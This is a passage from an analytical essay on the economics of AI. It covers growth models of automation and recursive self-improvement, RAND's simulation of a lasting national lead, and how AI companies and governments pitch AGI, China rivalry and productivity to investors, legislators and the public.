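In an economy of roughly $30 trillion, Arnon's estimated gain of 1.5 percent would be about $450 billion a year. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend well over that on capital projects in 2026 alone. The comparison doesn't prove that the spending is foolish, because the gain would recur every year and other countries would have gains of their own. But users would keep part of the gain, and someone who accepted Arnon's estimate would have trouble justifying the current scale of investment by productivity alone.

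The inputs are uncertain, though. Arnon's 25 percent saving averages studies of tools that are now several generations old, including ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) puts the average saving at about 80 percent. Anthropic had its model, Claude, estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 sampled conversations would take with and without help. It extrapolated the saving to an extra 1.8 percentage points a year of American labour productivity growth. It later cut that figure roughly in half to allow for tasks at which Claude fails, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. Even the lower figure may be too high, because Claude was estimating its own usefulness on tasks that people had chosen to bring to it. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial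 Intelligence*, combine estimates for 65 American industries and get up to 0.9 percentage points a year of TFP growth.

Even with very generous inputs, this method does not predict explosive growth. If AI did every task that Arnon counts as exposed and saved all the labour cost, the gain would be 0.40 × 0.55, or 22 percent. Spread over ten years, that is about 2 percent a year. This is only a rough ceiling, because the method is an approximation for small changes. For growth to keep accelerating, extra output has to produce more or better AI, and Arnon's estimate explicitly leaves out any effect of AI on innovation.

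### When machines replace workers

In an ordinary economy, a firm that doubles its machines without hiring anyone gets less than twice the output, because there are not enough people to run them. That limit goes away if machines can do everything workers do. Output buys machines, machines produce more output, and growth no longer depends on how fast the population grows or learns. Let $i$ be the share of output that the economy invests, $b$ the yearly output from a dollar's worth of machines, and $d$ the fraction of machines that wears out each year. Then the growth rate is

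$$g = i \times b - d.$$

If investment is 20 percent of output, depreciation is 5 percent and each dollar of machines yields 40 cents of output a year, the economy grows only 3 percent a year. If each dollar yields $1.15, it grows 18 percent. Full automation therefore removes one limit on growth but does not determine how fast the economy grows. If machines also keep improving, the yield $b$ rises every year and growth speeds up.

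In a scenario by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly before collapsing, and long-run growth is 18 percent a year. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites this rate alongside Aschenbrenner's suggestion that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more by the end of the decade. It also cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone and expects growth of about 5 percent a year until that happens. The growth rates in the other scenarios don't account for that possibility.

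In a review of the theory, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone.

### When AI does the research

Whether automated research feeds on itself depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, make this precise. They measure algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of given ability. Let $e$ be the percentage increase in the pace of new improvements when efficiency rises by 1 percent. Efficiency affects the pace along two paths:

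$$e = \text{direct effect} + (\text{efficiency} \to \text{capability}) \times (\text{capability} \to \text{research}).$$

The direct effect reflects whether past discoveries make the next one easier or harder. The second term represents recursive self-improvement. If $e$ is above 1, progress accelerates even if developers add no chips or staff.

Suppose that the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. If $e$ is 0.8, the next two take about 14 and 16 months, and progress keeps slowing. If $e$ is 1.2, they take about 10 and 9 months, and the doubling time shrinks so quickly that efficiency would become infinite in under eight years. A real laboratory would reach some other limit first, but its efficiency could rise a great deal before then.

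Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI tests, made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and rising, based on AI engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work. This estimate is compatible with Amodei's statement that AI has become the main driver of faster progress, because developers are still adding chips and people. Extrapolating from that progress without accounting for these additions would be a mistake.

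*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that AI systems that do research must become more efficient as well as more capable. Efficiency gains let a developer run more of them on the same chips, much as population growth supplies more human scientists. Without these gains, the number of AI researchers stays fixed, which is not enough to sustain exponential growth.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes a second feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years.

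### Weak links

An economy can have infinitely good software and still need someone to rewire the building. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build a growth model around this point. They call the tasks that hold everything else back "weak links". How much such tasks matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When $\sigma$ is below 1, no amount of one task can fully replace another. If AI performed a fraction $s$ of the economy's work infinitely well and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

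$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}.$$

The formula gives these results for a third of the economy, Jones and Tonetti's rough figure for all cognitive work.

| Elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$ | Gain in output |
|---|---|
| 0.3 (their preferred value) | 19% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 238% |
| 1 or more | Unlimited |

Much of the gap between the low and high growth estimates comes from different assumptions about whether the need for human work will limit growth. Economists who expect modest growth think that people will have to do some essential work for a long time, and that the rest of the economy cannot do without it. Those who expect explosive growth think that AI and robots will take over that work too, or that the economy will become able to do without it. Coey (2026) gives much the same explanation in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*.

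Jones and Tonetti then let automation spread and speed up research. If AI continues historical patterns, growth rises to only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent above their previous trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and incomes become infinite by about 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critique by the blogger Bayesian Investor, quotes 13 percent growth for 2040, apparently from a later version of the fast case. The blogger considers this too low and expects at least 30 percent, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti imagine.

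The historical calibration is less reliable than the formula. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, an approach they call heroic. Those figures imply that machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. I trust the weak-links argument much more than the dates derived from it.

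In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while making its dangers arrive sooner. Large gains require automating nearly every link in the chain, but an attacker who uses AI to hack the financial system has to break only one.

### RAND's model of a lasting lead

Faster growth does not give a country a lasting lead if its rivals soon grow just as fast. In the RAND study *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) models a leader economy and a follower economy to find out when an early advantage grows instead of fading.

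The model tracks three gaps. The technology gap $T$ measures how much better the leader's AI is, the deployment gap $D$ how much more widely its economy uses AI, and the hardware gap $H$ how much more capacity it has to run AI. All are logarithms, so zero means parity. The leader starts with an advantage that lasts for some months and then fades. After that, if chips are plentiful, the gaps change each year as follows:

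$$\dot T = \lambda_T T + \beta D$$

$$\dot D = \rho T + \lambda_D D$$

$$\dot H = \mu Y + \lambda_H H$$

Here $Y$ is the gap in income per head. Each $\lambda$ is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks on its own, and it is usually negative because followers copy, hire and invest. If $\lambda$ is −0.14, the gap halves in five years. The other coefficients measure feedbacks. Running AI widely produces data and experience that improve it ($\beta$), better AI gets used more widely ($\rho$), and a richer country buys more hardware ($\mu$).

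With plentiful chips and both $\lambda_T$ and $\lambda_D$ negative, the gaps widen if

$$\beta\rho > \lambda_T\lambda_D.$$

Suppose $\lambda_T$ and $\lambda_D$ are both −0.2, so the right side is 0.04. If $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both 0.1, the left side is 0.01 and the lead fades. If they are both 0.3, the left side is 0.09 and the lead grows by about 10 percent a year. Deployment alone can therefore produce lasting dominance in this model, even if the follower keeps copying the leader's technology and AI never improves itself. Recursive self-improvement makes $\lambda_T$ positive, and then any lead grows.

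Chips may run short as deployment spreads. The model then holds deployment back to what the hardware can run, which sounds like good news for the follower. But the leader can spend its higher income on more chips, run more AI, learn from it and become richer still. With fast-moving capital and a negative $\lambda_T$, the gaps widen through this loop if

$$\beta\mu > \lambda_T(\lambda_H + \mu).$$

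If $\lambda_T$ and $\lambda_H$ are both −0.2 and $\mu$ is 0.05, this requires $\beta$ to be above 0.6, so learning from use has to be strong.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times over 20 simulated years, drawing the coefficients at random from wide ranges. The initial lead lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and capital moved to productive uses either quickly or slowly.

| Initial lead | Fast capital: lead fades | Fast capital: 100-fold income gap | Slow capital: lead fades | Slow capital: 100-fold income gap |
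|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 46% | 24% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 53% | 22% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 57% | 20% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 62% | 20% | 58% |

Sytsma calls a self-reinforcing lead a decisive economic advantage, and one emerged in about 79 percent of all runs. In 51 percent of all runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which from parity requires growing about 26 percentage points faster every year. In the other 28 percent where the lead became self-reinforcing, the leader ended up only about 30 percent richer on average, a gap that already exists between many rich countries.

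Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 included self-improving AI. Reinvestment in hardware drove another 80, and the loop between deployment and learning drove 2. The values Sytsma sampled make that loop easy to start, but a shortage of chips usually limits deployment before the gap becomes extreme.

These shares depend on the range of $\lambda_T$ that Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew $\lambda_T$ evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, which means that AI improves itself by assumption in about 62 percent of the runs. About 78 percent of those runs reached a 100-fold gap, compared with 5 to 6 percent of the others. For someone who doubts recursive self-improvement, the 5 to 6 percent figure is much more relevant than the headline share. The upper limit of 0.5 rests on a guess that a quarter of the leader's extra software progress is unavailable to the follower.

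A longer lead makes dominance more extreme but hardly changes how often the lead fades, because the equations are nearly linear. A bigger initial gap makes later gaps larger without changing whether they grow or shrink. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster the further they fell behind, the gap could stabilize at a very large size instead of growing forever.

The study also tests what a follower could do once the leader is five times richer. A strong policy of denial, which restricts the leader's chips and slows its research, prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 percent of the cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12 percent of those with it. A strong effort to keep the leader's AI out of other markets prevented that gap in 19 percent and 1 percent of cases, respectively. These results provide little evidence about American export controls if the United States is ahead, because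 they test a follower's measures against a leader.

Two assumptions matter especially if the model is used to justify racing. The first is that AI can perfectly replace human labour. Sytsma relaxes this in an appendix, but still assumes AI can make up for a shortage of people fairly easily, with $\sigma$ above 1. At Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3, wider deployment could add only a limited amount to the income gap, although better technology could still widen it.

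The second assumption is that the leader can deploy AGI reliably. The model leaves out misuse, misaligned AI and loss of control, so its leader never has to stop a deployment or recover from a disaster. Sytsma presents the results as conditional on solving those problems. A government that cited the results as a reason to cut safety work would be assuming that the problems this work is meant to solve were already solved.

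### The historical case for diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, puts deployment at the centre of great-power competition in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that a country's rise depends more on how widely it spreads general-purpose technologies, which improve many industries over decades, than on whether it dominates a new industry while profits are high, as a common view holds.

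In the late nineteenth century Germany dominated synthetic dyes, but the United States became the leading industrial power by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across its factories. A century later Japan overtook American companies in consumer electronics and memory chips, but the American economy, which used computers more widely, stayed ahead. Ding attributes the difference to education and training, which gave the successful countries many ordinary engineers who could adapt a new technology to a particular factory or office. A small elite of inventors could not replace them. For AI, this argument favours training and adoption over racing to build the best model.

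Three industrial revolutions are a small sample, and AI able to do research may break the pattern. Skilled people are the scarce resource in Ding's history, but such AI could supply the skill, including the skill needed to adapt AI to a factory. A country with few engineers might then adopt AI quickly. This would help followers as well as leaders, provided they could get the AI. The leader would gain a lasting advantage only if it could keep its best systems to itself or improve them faster than others could copy them.

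Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader case for gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Their definition of "normal" includes transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet. They separate the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products and from their adoption, and argue that different factors limit the speed of each. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work to suit them. Caution slows adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use.

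The reply is that AI research faces fewer of these constraints, since a developer can put a new model to work on its own code the same day, without waiting for a hospital or a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that much useful knowledge comes only from experience in the world, and that a smarter model does not speed up a clinical trial. Both arguments could be right. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as skill at AI research, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. The narrow ones could accelerate while the rest of the economy changes at an ordinary pace.

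In that case, growth statistics would look normal for years, but a country could still gain a dangerous lead in any field where narrow skills are enough. One example is finding flaws in a rival's software, which does not require reorganising a hospital or retraining a workforce first.

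## What companies and governments say to different audiences

Few legislators or shareholders read growth models, and most of what they hear about AGI, productivity and China comes from companies and officials who want something from them. Speeches, share prospectuses and policy papers show which reasons a speaker gave each audience, but not why the speaker chose them, because a company that expects AGI by 2028 could give the same reasons as one that only wants cheap electricity.

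### How researchers count arguments

A researcher who analyses texts systematically chooses a set of documents and a unit, such as the word, the sentence or the statement. The researcher then writes a list of categories, called codes, and assigns them to each unit. Ideally two people do this separately, since they may disagree about what counts as an appeal to rivalry. Cohen's kappa measures how far they agree beyond chance:

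$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of units on which the coders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each coder marks a tenth of all statements as appeals to rivalry, they would agree by chance on 82 percent of them. Even actual agreement of 90 percent would then give a kappa of only 0.44, which is mediocre.

Counts of how often a document mentions China depend on which terms are included. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a May 2026 article in the AI policy news outlet Transformer, reports that China comes up more than 30 times in the proposals that OpenAI (2025) sent to the White House for its AI Action Plan. That figure is right only if it includes "PRC" (People's Republic of China) and "CCP" (Chinese Communist Party), since the word "China" itself appears three times.

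Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, coded statements by theme from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings produced 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach found three beliefs that industry witnesses often voiced and senators took up: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies building it serve American values. The belief in inevitability underlies the assumption in many race models that a rival will build AGI whatever anyone else does, though it is not itself a rationale for investing.

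Altman told the subcommittee that OpenAI hoped to build tools that could help with climate change and cancer, but that its systems could not yet do so. At the next hearing the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without repeating Altman's qualification.

The study provides weaker evidence of how common any of this was, because Leach gives representative quotations without frequencies and does not report a second coder. The witness numbers are also inconsistent. Leach says industry supplied ten of sixteen participants, although 21 people testified. Leach's table lists eight of the 17 witnesses at the first five hearings under the technology industry alone. It lists two more, Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, under both industry and academia, and Bengio had signed a public letter calling for a pause in AI development. The largest estimate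 of AI's benefits, $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had also signed the letter, so enthusiasm about AGI was not confined to people selling it. Leach also concludes that the promises are hype, but coding transcripts cannot establish that.

Transformer's article previewed a broader study of industry rhetoric by its author, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, who edits Transformer. The study seems to have since appeared as *When the Chips Are Down*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, which Rendall and colleagues cited in October 2026. The preview traces one argument about competition with China through several disputes. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators questioning him about a privacy scandal that restricting facial recognition would leave Americans behind Chinese competitors. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the armed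 forces, used the argument to call for a larger Pentagon AI budget, and both won large contracts. Anthropic uses it to support chip export controls, while Nvidia says that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Both sides of a dispute can use the argument because it usually leaves out what winning would consist of.

### OpenAI's requests to the White House

OpenAI sent its submission in March 2025. On the first page, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, writes that American AI is approaching AGI and that the Chinese Communist Party is determined to overtake it by 2030. He then promises significant productivity gains over the next decade. OpenAI therefore gives all three rationales before it asks for anything. It uses the term "AGI" four times, always in the introduction, but cites rivalry with China in support of each of its five proposals.

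| What OpenAI asked for | How it invoked China | What OpenAI would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Federal relief from state AI laws, in exchange for voluntary co-operation | State laws are easier to enforce against American firms | Fewer rules and some protection from liability |
| Export controls that favour friendly countries | American AI should spread before Chinese AI does | More foreign customers, without country caps on compute |
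| Freedom to train on copyrighted works | Chinese developers will use the works anyway | A stronger defence against publishers' lawsuits |
| Public guarantees, tax credits and faster permits | Investment will otherwise go to Chinese-backed projects | Cheaper finance and electricity |
| Faster government purchasing | China has ambitious targets for official use of AI | A very large customer |

OpenAI could gain from every one of these and still be right about them, but its view of the national interest never conflicts with its own interests. The copyright argument is the weakest. OpenAI writes that if Chinese developers have unlimited data and American companies lack fair use, the legal exception that permits some unlicensed copying, then "the race for AI is effectively over". But a company without fair use could still buy licences. That would raise its costs, perhaps by a lot, but the submission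 gives no reason to think this would decide a contest between countries.

OpenAI also argues for investment in the introduction, where it says that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If each extra unit of intelligence takes ten times the resources, the fifth unit costs 10,000 times as much as the first. Spending on that scale makes sense only if each unit is worth at least ten times the one before, or if costs fall quickly enough to make up the difference. OpenAI says that the price of a given level of capability falls about tenfold a year, and that it believes the value of intelligence rises "super-exponentially". It supports the first claim with a price comparison between two of its models and offers no evidence for the second. Falling prices also help imitators, so how much of the value OpenAI would keep remains uncertain.

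### The same companies before other audiences

| | To investors | To legislators and officials | To the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AGI, and profit as a measure of it | Rivalry, with AGI as the opening | Prosperity from AI "as it advances" |
| Microsoft | Deployment: customers want more capacity | Rivalry, decided by worldwide adoption | Deployment, judged by economic growth |
| Anthropic | AI that improves AI, with China as a business risk | Rivalry, made urgent by a short timeline | AGI, with warnings |

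OpenAI has described AGI to its backers in different ways. Its corporate papers advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody could know what role money would play after AGI. Its agreement with Microsoft defined AGI in financial terms, as AI able to generate $100 billion in profits, according to press reports cited by the AI Now Institute. OpenAI has long emphasised China to officials. Altman warned American intelligence officers in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in public money so that OpenAI could match it, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

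OpenAI's submission to the White House refers to the freedom to benefit "from AGI", while the summary it published for general readers the same day says "AI as it advances" instead. One phrase is weak evidence, and an editor may have changed it for readability, but the difference fits a wider pattern of reserving the term "AGI" for readers who already have a view of it.

Microsoft gives its shareholders the plainest version of the deployment rationale. On quarterly earnings calls, its finance chief, Amy Hood, has defended the company's AI spending by pointing to orders that customers have already signed and to a shortage of capacity. That argument hardly depends on China. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Senate in May 2025 that the contest with China would depend mainly on whose technology the rest of the world adopted. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, told an interviewer that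 the real benchmark for AI was the world economy growing at 10 percent. These statements are consistent, and all support the case for selling more cloud services.

Some companies raise the rivalry with investors as well as politicians. The AI Now Institute records that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told investors in early 2025 that the company was dedicated to serving the West and the United States. Palantir's customers include governments that buy weapons, so the rivalry gives its shareholders reason to expect future sales.

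Anthropic's case is the best documented. In October it filed a prospectus, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), before selling shares to the public. The prospectus describes how Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Shareholders can sue over misleading statements or omissions in a prospectus, so lawyers have a strong reason to list every danger they can think of. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the warning that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

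Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the risk section of Anthropic's filing is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's and 50,400 for that of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company. The Quantinuum figure suggests that much of the length reflects recent legal habits. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that very little of the section concerns risks to anyone other than investors, and wants a second prospectus written for the public. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows the industry, finds in his close reading, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly. He thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

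Anthropic's account of its business plan is more informative than the list of dangers, because the company has more to lose from being vague there. Mowshowitz interprets the core of the plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this. Anthropic therefore presents AI that builds better AI to investors as a commercial necessity, and to readers of Amodei's essays as a reason for caution. Mowshowitz also finds that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators unilaterally but wants most other measures for slowing down to bind the whole industry. About a month later, Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks.

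Anthropic also describes China differently to shareholders and policymakers. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) lists the business risks it presents to shareholders. Stricter Western rules could let competitors elsewhere grow faster, Washington could forbid dealings with customers linked to China, and Beijing could retaliate. Anthropic also warns of "political backlash" over its positions on safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). Five months earlier, the company had asked policymakers for tighter restrictions on China and presented them as a historic opportunity.

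### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper subtitled "Two scenarios for global AI leadership", connects the three rationales more closely than any other company document. Anthropic expects transformative AI, which it calls a "country of geniuses", by 2028. It argues that whichever political system produces the best AI will shape the rules for using it, and that the Chinese Communist Party would use it to automate repression, which has so far needed human enforcers. American and allied companies control most of the advanced chips. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories stay close by smuggling chips or renting them abroad, and by distillation, which here means collecting American models' answers through fraudulent accounts and training on them. If governments closed both routes, the United States might "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months.

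The contest has four fronts. Intelligence is about who has the most capable models, and Anthropic considers it the most important. Domestic adoption is about how well a country uses AI in business and government. Global distribution is about whose chips and models other countries use, and resilience is about political stability during the economic change. Anthropic concedes that China could win with slightly worse models by using them faster and selling them cheaply, which is close to Ding's argument that diffusion decides which powers rise. Anthropic's policy proposals do not reflect this very well, though. It asks for stricter chip controls, action against distillation and support for exports of American AI, but it proposes no specific measure to speed adoption at home and explicitly sets resilience aside.

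In the favourable scenario, the American lead is large and growing, allies support it, and Beijing has reasons to co-operate. In the unfavourable one, governments left the loopholes open, Chinese models are a few months behind, and Chinese hackers have access to critical systems around the world. Neither scenario includes an accident with American AI, an American government that abuses its lead, or tight controls that China overcomes. Everything goes well in the first and most things go badly in the second, so the policies under discussion are only one of several differences between them.

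#### Where a lead of 12 to 24 months could come from

Anthropic says that American models are now at least several months ahead, and cites an estimate that stronger restrictions would give the United States about 11 times the compute of China's AI sector. It does not show how it gets from there to 12 to 24 months. A rough calculation can. Let $r$ be the ratio of the two sides' compute, $a$ the ratio of their algorithmic efficiency, and $G$ the factor by which each side's compute and efficiency together grow in a year. The lead in years is then

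$$\text{lead} = \frac{\ln(r \times a)}{\ln G}.$$

If compute grows fivefold and efficiency threefold, $G$ is 15. With $r$ at 11 and no difference in algorithms, the lead is then about 11 months. A 12-month lead needs an algorithmic advantage of about 1.4 times, which seems attainable, but a 24-month lead needs one of about 20 times in addition to the advantage in chips. The lower end of Anthropic's range is therefore plausible even if Chinese laboratories can keep learning American methods, while the upper end requires that they mostly can't.

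The formula also implies that the acceleration the paper predicts would shorten the lead. If $G$ rose to 50, the same advantage in chips would give a lead of only 7 months, because the follower would also be moving faster. Anthropic replies that more compute lets a laboratory run more experiments and discover better algorithms, so $a$ would grow as well. That is possible, but then chips alone would not secure the lead, which would depend on recursive self-improvement favouring the leader. In Sytsma's simulations, too, a longer initial lead hardly changed whether the lead lasted.

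OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about what decides the contest with China. OpenAI told the White House that access to data could end it. Anthropic writes that talent, data and algorithms are "irrelevant if the compute is insufficient". Each company was asking the government to act on the input it described as decisive.

#### Whether a lead would make AI safer

Anthropic argues that close competition pushes companies to release models before testing them properly and makes governments afraid to regulate. It says a comfortable lead would relieve this pressure, and that China would be more willing to discuss safety with a stronger partner. As evidence, Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations by last year. It also cites an American government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers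 used a common trick for evading safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

Those figures are good evidence that Chinese models had weaker safeguards, but they don't show whether American developers would be more careful with a longer lead, which is the claim that needs support. Anthropic's closest competitors are American, and a two-year lead over China would not change the race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The company also tells shareholders in the prospectus that it must automate AI research or lose to its rivals, and export controls on China would not remove that pressure.

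A second difficulty is how China would react. Rendall and colleagues think that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold, even if it is not racing now. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, argues that American attempts to hold China back risk conflict and ruin the prospects for a common safety framework. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts, but wants to hold them from a position of great strength. A government that expects permanent inferiority may see little reason to attend, but a rival that has nearly caught up may also refuse because it could hope to win outright. Neither side has much evidence about which is more likely.

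Chinese laboratories copy Anthropic's products and sell cheaper ones, so stopping distillation and limiting their access to chips would protect Anthropic's revenue. The company also sells American AI abroad. It does give up Chinese customers, though this is a much smaller sacrifice than it would be for Nvidia.

### Government texts

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission put a Manhattan Project to build AGI at the top of its recommendations to Congress. The programme would have given AI, cloud and data-centre companies multi-year contracts and priority in the supply of materials. Unlike the wartime project, which belonged to the government and made one kind of weapon in secret, it would have paid private companies to develop a general product that they also sold. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who publicly championed the proposal, was an adviser to Palantir's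 chief executive.

The first line of the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also puts the United States in a race, this time for "global dominance" in AI, on the grounds that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. Transformer summarises the measures as fewer regulations, faster construction, discouragement of state AI laws and more government purchasing. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, then the president's chief AI official, defined victory as the world running on American technology. Within eight months the official goal had moved from acquiring AGI, the strong version of the rivalry rationale, to market share, the modest version. Both goals were described as a race, and many of the requests for permits and public money stayed the same.

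The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 is about deployment. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" and to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their release. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment. In the terms of the race models, he was claiming that $c$, the added danger of haste, is smaller than the benefit of coming first. This claim is a premise of the strategy, which contains no estimate of either quantity.

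Companies can tailor a message for shareholders or senators, but a government's rivals can also read its public strategy. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the research institute New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant said that its opening line made things very difficult for people in China who argue for safety rules, according to Transformer.

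### Whether a company's interest discredits its argument

AI Now, a non-profit that campaigns against concentrated power in the technology industry, argues that talk of AGI and talk of a race both serve dominant companies. In its account, the promise that AGI is always about to arrive keeps investment flowing, and because AGI might solve any problem, it takes priority over every other use of the money. Talk of a race casts demands for regulation as a threat to the nation and makes the leading firms too strategically important to fail. AI Now says that opponents of a federal privacy law, of antitrust bills in 2022 and of an AI accountability bill all used the race argument. As a warning, it cites the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars, partly out of fear of Japan, and which failed to meet its own goals for AI.

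There is decent evidence that the China argument persuades policymakers. Responsible Statecraft reports that the investor Marc Andreessen has said policymakers who favour regulation change their minds when he mentions China. Andreessen has some reason to exaggerate his influence. A review of the literature on an "AI cold war" by He and Heeks found critics who accuse both technology firms and defence contractors of using the argument in much the same way. Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, goes further and writes that US-associated actors almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Studies of American speeches cannot establish whether that is true, because it depends on evidence about China.

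The obvious reply is that an interested party may still be right. A drug company profits from saying that its drug works, and some drugs work. What matters is how much more likely the company would be to make the statement if it were true:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{statement if true})}{P(\text{statement if false})}.$$

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance of AGI within five years. An AI company has a 90 percent chance of announcing that AGI is close if that is true, and an 80 percent chance if it is false. The announcement would raise the person's estimate to only 53 percent. A statement that the company had a 30 percent chance of making if true and a 5 percent chance if false would raise it to 86 percent. A statement that serves the speaker's interests is therefore weak evidence for a claim, though those interests are not evidence against it.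 Statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve more weight.

AI Now argues that even warnings of catastrophe, which seem to go against a company's interests, are advertising because they make AI look all-powerful. Sometimes they surely are, but if optimism and alarm both count as marketing, the theory fits anything a company might say and can't help distinguish sincere claims from insincere ones. It also explains the disputes over exports poorly, as AI Now partly recognises when it notes that chip restrictions have made Nvidia and Oracle deeply unhappy. People who already believe that AGI is near are also unusually likely to found or join a company trying to build it, so sincere belief and financial interest would go together even if nobody had changed their opinion for money.

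AI Now's case rests partly on its view in 2025 that the models were shallow and that talk of AGI hid this. Anthropic reports that a year later, Firefox's developers used its Mythos Preview model to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. This makes the promise of AGI harder to dismiss as a way to raise money, though it doesn't prove that AGI is close.

The critics also have interests and funders. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. The foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million, has close links with Anthropic, and funded RAND and a Georgetown research centre whose former staff helped to design the chip controls that the article examines. Transformer takes AI risk seriously and favours international co-operation, as might be expected of an outlet with that funder. The article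 also gives an unflattering account of the funder's influence in Washington, and by the reasoning above, that part deserves the most weight.

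## What spending, revenue and market prices show

The spending and revenue that companies report are a good check on the deployment rationale, which depends on customers paying enough to justify the investment. Share and bond prices are a rougher measure of what investors expect.

### Capital expenditure and how companies finance it

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent just over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's count. Meta, unlike the other three, builds mostly for its own use. The quarterly figure for Microsoft comes from *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社.

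| | Third quarter of 2026 | Change from a year earlier | Plan for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | +118% | $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | +114% | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | +30% | $170 billion |
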